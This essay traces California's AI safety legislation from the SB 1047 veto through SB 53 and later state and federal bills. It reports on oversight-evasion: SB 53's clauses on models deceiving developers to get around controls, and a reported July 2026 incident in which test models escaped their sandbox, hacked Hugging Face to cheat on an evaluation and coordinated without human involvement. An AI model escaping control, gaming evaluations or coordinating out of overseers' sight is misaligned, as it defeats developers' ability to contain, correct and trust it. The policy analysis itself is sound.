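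Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. He was surprised that they would obstruct a state's progress while Congress itself was gridlocked on AI.

Industry pressure on Newsom is well documented, but there is less evidence of how it affected his decision. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That total also covered dozens of other policies, and the bill had not yet reached Newsom's desk. Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, as Lovely reported in *Lies and deception*, and Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill.

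Newsom also had personal and financial ties to the industry. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt.

Supporters also lobbied Newsom. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainers signed a letter asking him not to stand up for just "a few Silicon Valley giants," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's sponsors said more than 4,000 people called his office in September. They also reported in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that 77% of California voters supported the bill.

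That figure appears to come from a poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, which asked about requiring companies to test their models. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll in which only 28% supported it. Most voters probably knew little about SB 1047, so their answers depended heavily on how each side described it. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but are weak evidence about this bill.

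### What explains the veto

Several of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's written reasons. Journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that lobbyists had got the veto they wanted and that Newsom would have rejected a more comprehensive bill too. Mowshowitz agreed, because Newsom had spent September worrying about a chilling effect and then faulted the bill for leaving out smaller developers. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, but it was narrower than SB 1047 in most respects, so it does not show whether his written reasons were sincere.

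Wiener offered another reason for doubt when he told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office during the legislative process. If Newsom's main concern had been the bill's scope, he could have asked legislators to change it while they were still amending the bill. But Newsom generally avoided taking positions on bills before they reached him, so his silence is weaker evidence than it might seem.

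Newsom did not always side with technology companies. That month he also signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which trade groups representing Meta and Google had opposed. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that a governor who can't predict a bill's effects, and who hears many companies call it dangerous, may think a veto is safer.

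Before the veto, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on such a bill could depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" had been. At Dreamforce, he had listened backstage as two AI experts argued about whether he should sign SB 1047. He may have been partly joking, but it doesn't sound as though he had a settled objection to compute thresholds.

The public record shows that opponents had access to Newsom and that he adopted some of their arguments. It does not show which conversation, letter or donation changed his decision, or whether any did. Based on his spoken remarks, the best-supported motive is concern about California's AI industry. That concern could have been sincere, a response to lobbying or both. He may also have believed the reasons he gave in writing, even if they were not the ones that mattered most.

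### Reactions to the veto

VentureBeat reported that LeCun called the veto "sensible." Newsom had accepted LeCun's view that model size was the wrong basis for regulation, but had rejected the idea that California could wait until the dangers were clearer. LeCun's one-word comment leaves unclear what he thought of that second point.

Ng (2024) was much more enthusiastic, writing "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He thanked LeCun for defending open research, and Li and her Stanford institute for connecting with politicians. He approvingly quoted Newsom's demand for evidence and hoped that future laws would rest on science rather than science fiction. He did not mention that Newsom took the risk of catastrophe seriously, or that Newsom never referred to open source in his veto message.

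Marc Andreessen, whose firm had led the investors' campaign, thanked Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline." His partner Martin Casado had also been a leading opponent, but Fortune reported that by December he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. It quoted him as saying, "clearly I've got a bias."

Bengio does not appear to have published a statement on the veto at the time, although the bill's sponsors offered journalists interviews with him that day. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) repeated his earlier judgment, shared with Hinton and Russell, that the bill was "remarkably light-touch."

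In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, noting that leading AI researchers had helped write it. Their expertise is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it is not the kind of data Newsom had asked for. Wiener's stronger complaint was practical: the largest developers still faced no binding American rules against catastrophic risks, and their voluntary promises were unenforceable. He welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California should help reduce them, and said he would work with the governor's experts on a new law the following year.

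## The expert report and SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, co-directed an AI institute at Stanford. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment. Jennifer Chayes was dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Wiener used it to expand SB 53, a much smaller bill he had introduced that January. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

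### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would decide how to manage their models' risks, because they know the models best, but they would have to disclose what they were doing, and others would have ways to check.

The working group based its argument for disclosure on the history of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more than anyone else about their products' dangers, and legislators can write better rules if companies share that knowledge. Casper and colleagues had used the same history to warn that calls for more evidence can delay regulation, and the working group responded to this problem by proposing that companies be required to provide the evidence.

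The expert report proposed several checks on what companies disclosed. One was a system for reporting incidents, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Collecting reports from both helps because a developer might never hear about harm on a user's computers, and a user can't tell whether others have had the same problem. Another check was independent evaluation, because a company has an interest in finding its own model safe.

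The working group also suggested protecting employees who report dangers in good faith, including when a company ignores its own safety policy without breaking any law. The report called for oversight of models that companies use internally, since a capable enough system might learn to deceive people and get around their controls before release.

### Marginal risk and thresholds

Chayes and colleagues advised legislators to focus on marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had helped develop that idea in the debate over open models.

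*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, said that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new one.

The working group compared possible thresholds for deciding which models to regulate by how early they can be determined, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify them. Training compute is known earliest, while scores on tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what legislators care about. The number of users helps show how far harm could spread, but is known only after release.

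The report concluded that no single threshold suits every purpose, and that governments should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which by default treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. European regulators can also consider other measures, such as a model's number of business users, and a scientific panel can flag models below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was above the European threshold but below California's.

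The working group warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model. A test based on company size could also catch a large firm in another industry that was only beginning to try out AI.

### Whether the report supplied a trajectory analysis

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces the working group's creation to Newsom's demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The group's report noted how quickly models had improved since the veto, but it mainly set out principles for making policy. It did not forecast when models would gain particular dangerous abilities, and its advice did not depend on such a forecast.

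Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research published in January 2025 by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries. Bommasani and Deborah Raji helped write the survey and also worked on the California report, which used the survey's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control over an AI system counted as a malfunction.

The Assembly committee relied more heavily on Bengio's report. It cited a projection that some models would take about 100 times as much compute to train by 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. A hundredfold increase over Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, would be about 2 × 10^27 operations, four times the largest training run Epoch knew of in mid-2026. Capabilities still advanced very quickly, so even an accurate compute forecast would not have been enough to predict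 what models could do.

The committee also quoted Bengio's report on the "evidence dilemma" facing governments. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but a government that waits for better evidence may be unprepared for a sudden advance. SB 53 required disclosure first and left decisions about stricter limits for later. Scott Singer, the working group's other lead writer, made this case for the law soon after it passed. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures."

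The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence on how AI is developing every year from 2027, and to recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered.

### How SB 53 passed

The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the bill contained its main duties for developers. Wiener added those on July 9 and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill in some ways, for example by requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency.

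Legislators weakened SB 53 again in early September to address opponents' concerns. They removed the requirement to disclose shutdown abilities and the independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 with 59 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the Senate's final vote the next day as 29 to 8, almost the same as the Senate's 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047.

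### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers," defined as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sets no minimum training cost. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve a model's reasoning. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

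This addresses one way that reasoning models could have fallen below the threshold, but not the larger problem that they need less compute to reach a given ability. Like SB 1047, SB 53 would probably not have covered OpenAI's o3.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to these companies. A startup that had raised $5 billion from investors but had little revenue would have only the lighter duties, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world.

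The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this test, quoting the working group's warning about company-based thresholds. They wanted the law to focus on the risk of a model rather than the size of its developer. The legislature partly conceded the point in its findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law. Newsom signed SB 53 even though he had made almost the same criticism of SB 1047.

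### What developers have to do

Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the company's use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and its response to incidents.

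The law does not set a minimum standard for these precautions. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that substantially helps novices make a virus, and another makes no such promise. If both release such a model, only the first has violated its framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also loosen their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main restraint is that customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies' promises.

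When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers have to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet this requirement with a system card, the technical report that many companies already publish with a new model.

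Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state keeps the summaries confidential.

SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Amodei had hoped SB 1047 would make companies honest in the same way.

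A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
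- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as a reportable incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, as the working group had recommended.

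The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

Other staff do not have this protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who discovered that the company was ignoring its framework could probably rely on California's general whistleblower law, because SB 53 makes doing so illegal, but would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no rule. The amendments also excluded contractors, including the outside testers and auditors on whom independent evaluation depends.

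The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. The Chamber and its allies still thought the penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

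### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute line kept, cost test dropped, revenue test added |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or for some routes $500 million in damage, plus comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Mostly weakened, with evading control added |
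| Duty of care | Reasonable care in testing and safeguards | None, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Dropped |
| Risky release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
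| Internal use | Banned if the risk is unreasonable, except for training and testing | Large developers send the state risk summaries | Ban dropped, reporting added |
| Open weights | Must test for and guard against dangerous modified copies | No specific duty for modified copies | Weakened |
| Regulator | Attorney General, Government Operations Agency and a new board | Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services, with advice from the Department of Technology | Weakened |
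| Penalties | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Cluster customers | Operators check customers buying enough compute for a covered model | No checks | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded | Kept |

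Apart from the dollar thresholds, SB 53 also defines harm more narrowly than SB 1047. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure if a model gave precise instructions to a human attacker, while SB 53 covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight." If criminals used a model's instructions to do $600 million of damage to hospitals, SB 53's definition would not cover it, because humans carried out the attack and the damage was below the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 also has no catch-all clause for comparable harms.

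The new definition is clearer about public information, which it exempts only if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form." The exemption would probably not cover a set of instructions that a model synthesized from scattered, obscure virology papers, since the instructions would differ substantially from the papers. SB 1047 had left that case open to argument.

### Where the changes came from

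The committee attributed the September cuts to opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Removing audits went against the advice of the working group, which had emphasized independent evaluation.

Meta's 2024 complaint about "standards that don't exist" is much weaker against SB 53, under which each company sets its own thresholds and explains how it uses whatever standards are available. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement to test how people might modify a model, which was central to LeCun's and Meta's objections. The Chamber and its allies still wanted the law to specify that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified. No document shows that Meta's or LeCun's arguments caused these changes, but the new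 law does much of what they wanted.

The record does not show that any one argument led legislators to leave SB 1047's duty of care and ban on risky releases out of SB 53. Both omissions are consistent with the working group's preference for disclosure and with Li's and LeCun's objections to liability. The legislature still states in its findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care," but a finding creates no duty that the Attorney General can enforce.

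SB 53 fits poorly with Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. He had criticized the earlier bill's reliance on compute and cost, yet SB 53 kept a compute threshold. It dropped the reasonable care, audit and shutdown requirements, which he had not criticized. One reasonable defense is that a rough threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because the developer of a harmless model has to publish some documents but doesn't risk a large judgment. But SB 53 doesn't address the small, specialized models that Newsom had warned about.

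### Models that evade control

In one respect, SB 53 addresses Bengio's concern about AI systems that resist human control more directly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047's autonomy clause applied only to conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and escaping a developer's control is not in itself a crime.

SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Developers' frameworks must address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight, and developers must report serious cases of a model deceiving them, even if nobody is hurt.

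SB 1047 would have required developers to report some incidents of this kind, but SB 53 describes the behavior more directly. Its weakness is that it mostly requires companies to explain how they handle such behavior. SB 53 would not require a developer to stop using a model it found evading control, unless the developer's own framework did.

### What the participants made of SB 53

Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. In a letter that the committee reproduced, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar safety practices. It also argued, as Bengio had for SB 1047, that without a law, competition could lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

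Meta was less hostile in public to SB 53 than it had been to SB 1047 in 2024. TechCrunch reported that Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step toward balanced regulation.

Bengio and LeCun were much less prominent in this debate than in 2024, and neither appears in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Their earlier statements give some idea of how the law compares with what they wanted. SB 53 is largely a transparency law, and LeCun had told the US Senate that he was open to transparency requirements. It also writes companies' voluntary promises into law, as Bengio had wanted, but it doesn't require audits, so companies judge their own compliance even more than they would have under SB 1047.

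In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office called the new rules "commonsense guardrails" that would also encourage innovation. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

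### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published a framework for complying with it the month before. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. Such disputes over what a framework means are likely to recur when companies set their own rules.

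California does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under the law by early December 2026. The number of incidents companies have reported is not yet public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first yearly summary from the Office of Emergency Services is not due until January 2027.

The law's most important test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an open-model platform that had criticized SB 1047 two years earlier. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar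 escapes within days.

None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state confirmed the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

The law's text helps explain why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one reportedly injured nobody. The deception clause doesn't require an injury, but breaking through a technical barrier doesn't necessarily deceive the developer. Under that clause, the incident would also have had to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One of the September amendments had limited several kinds of incident to those that caused harm.

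SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover it. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours if the models were above the bill's thresholds and the escape demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the second condition, since stealing test answers is far less serious than causing a $500 million disaster. But models that can break out of one company's controls and into another company's systems have shown much of the ability needed to cause such a disaster. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

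The escapes also changed OpenAI's position. On August 21 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that large companies could afford the expense more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

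That motive may be real, but the law does have a gap. Its reporting system, meant to warn the state of danger, missed the clearest public examples so far of AI models escaping their developers' control, because nobody had been hurt yet. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting, outside checks on companies' frameworks and a way to require the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

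## Audits, liability and powers to stop a release since SB 53

SB 53 left out SB 1047's yearly audits, its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the state's power to sue for damages. By December 2026, Illinois had required audits and California had written rules for auditors. Several bills in Congress would let federal officials stop a release, but none had become law. Legislators had done the least on liability, and a group of nonprofits had gone to court without waiting for legislation.

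### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. SB 813 expressly excludes any such requirement, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the bill's framework "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

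AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors mostly have to file information, such as the standards they apply. SB 813 creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization," for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must set the criteria by January 1, 2028.

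AB 1405 also has rules on independence. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Under SB 813, a verification organization may charge the company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. A company that dislikes a report can still choose a different auditor next time, as it could have under SB 1047.

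Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit and a redacted public report. California's registry will open three years after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

An audit's effect in court changed a great deal as SB 813 went through the legislature. Under an early draft, certification would have been a defense to liability if a model injured someone, even if the victim could show the developer had been careless. A later draft presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, almost the same words SB 1047 used for a developer's safety protocol. The early drafts would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for audits, but would have made it harder for people their models harmed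 to win lawsuits.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, according to MLex (2026). BSA, a software trade group, objected that AI standards were still developing and that California should not create a separate system. Meta had similarly complained in 2024 that standards were missing. This objection is weaker against a law that sets up working groups to identify standards but does not require anyone to meet them.

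### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

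The Illinois auditor has a narrower job than SB 1047's auditor would have had. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks. If a framework promises ten days of outside testing, the auditor can check that the testing lasted ten days. SB 1047's auditor would also have had to assess whether a careful developer would have allowed a month.

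OpenAI and Anthropic supported this law too. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic had praised SB 53 for avoiding prescriptive mandates. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in an essay quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted qualified outsiders to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If models failed, he wrote, "their release should be blocked or reversed." In 2024 he had doubted that the Attorney General should be able to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

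Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, was less bold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it was at the time.

### New York's ban on risky releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," a ban very close to SB 1047's. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

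Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of New York's RAISE Act with text based on SB 53. After negotiations, she signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. The agreed amendments removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a new office to oversee compliance. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

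Two legislatures had now approved a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and both times a governor kept it from taking effect. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the two states define reportable incidents in much the same way. New York's law would therefore probably not have required OpenAI to report the escape of its models in July 2026, which injured nobody.

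### Federal power over releases

Members of Congress first proposed weaker powers than those in SB 1047. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which required transparency and outside audits.

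The July bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill's heavier duties depended on how much a company had spent on AI development over the previous three years, so unlike SB 53, it could fully cover a startup with little revenue.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. It also complained that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the federal system of outside checks would take years to build.

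The proposals had become much stronger by December 4, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, two weeks after publishing an outline. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

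| Measure | Who would assess a model | Who could stop its release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Developer, or a court if the Attorney General sued |
| RAISE Act as passed | Developer | Developer, or a court if the state sued |
| RAISE Act with agreed amendments | Developer | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Federal government |
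| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Federal government, which must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system that requires approval before release. SB 1047 would not have required this approval, though Bengio had suggested licensing in 2023.

Advance approval matters most for open weights, because a licensing agency would decide before anyone could download a copy. The delay could also do harm. Closed models are only six to seven months ahead of open ones in cyberattack skills, so a two-month review would use up about a third of that lead unless foreign developers also had to wait.

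A licensing agency would also have to tell companies in advance what counts as safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because the evaluations and audits it proposed relied on methods that "do not yet exist." This problem would be more serious under the MONITOR Act, since a bad test could keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval.

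Under the draft SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before public release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities, or how much computing power and other resources went into developing them. LeCun had objected that SB 1047 would regulate research and development. That description fits the SAFE AI Act better, because SB 1047 set conditions for training a large model but did not limit the pace of research.

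Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the pace METR measured in 2025, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about sixfold in those 18 months.

A separate bill would bring back SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Under SB 1047,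 the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court to order a shutdown.

### Liability for what models do on their own

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the draft, OpenAI could have been liable for the harm from the July attack on Hugging Face, since nobody had told its models to break in. SB 1047 would have let only the Attorney General sue, and only over a breach of the bill's safety rules.

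Li's and LeCun's objection about paying for other people's crimes is weaker here, because no outsider chose to misuse the model. If a developer could escape liability by showing it had been careful, the draft would be close to an ordinary negligence rule. If developers had no such defense, the draft would impose the strict liability Gabriel Weil had wanted, at least for models that act on their own.

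Others want to change state law. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers liable for defective goods. In the bill's findings, the institute says that existing law is inconsistent when courts apply it to AI, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that buy from them. If the institute is right, the existing right to sue that Wiener pointed to in 2024 protected victims less than he implied.

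### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

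The state's main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, a ruling that may help the nonprofits. They can win a court order or the return of money, but not damages.

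Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had broken a specific duty, such as testing a model before release, and could then have asked for an order about that model. The nonprofits instead have to persuade a judge that a whole line of research is an unfair business practice, without a statute that defines which models are too dangerous. California courts often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness in such cases, so the companies can point to benefits in medicine and science. Their leaders' warnings are evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but a judge may think a decision this large belongs to the legislature.

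In September, Public Citizen had also co-signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories also wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law.

### The federal order and industry spending

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. The department announced a task force for these legal challenges in January 2026.

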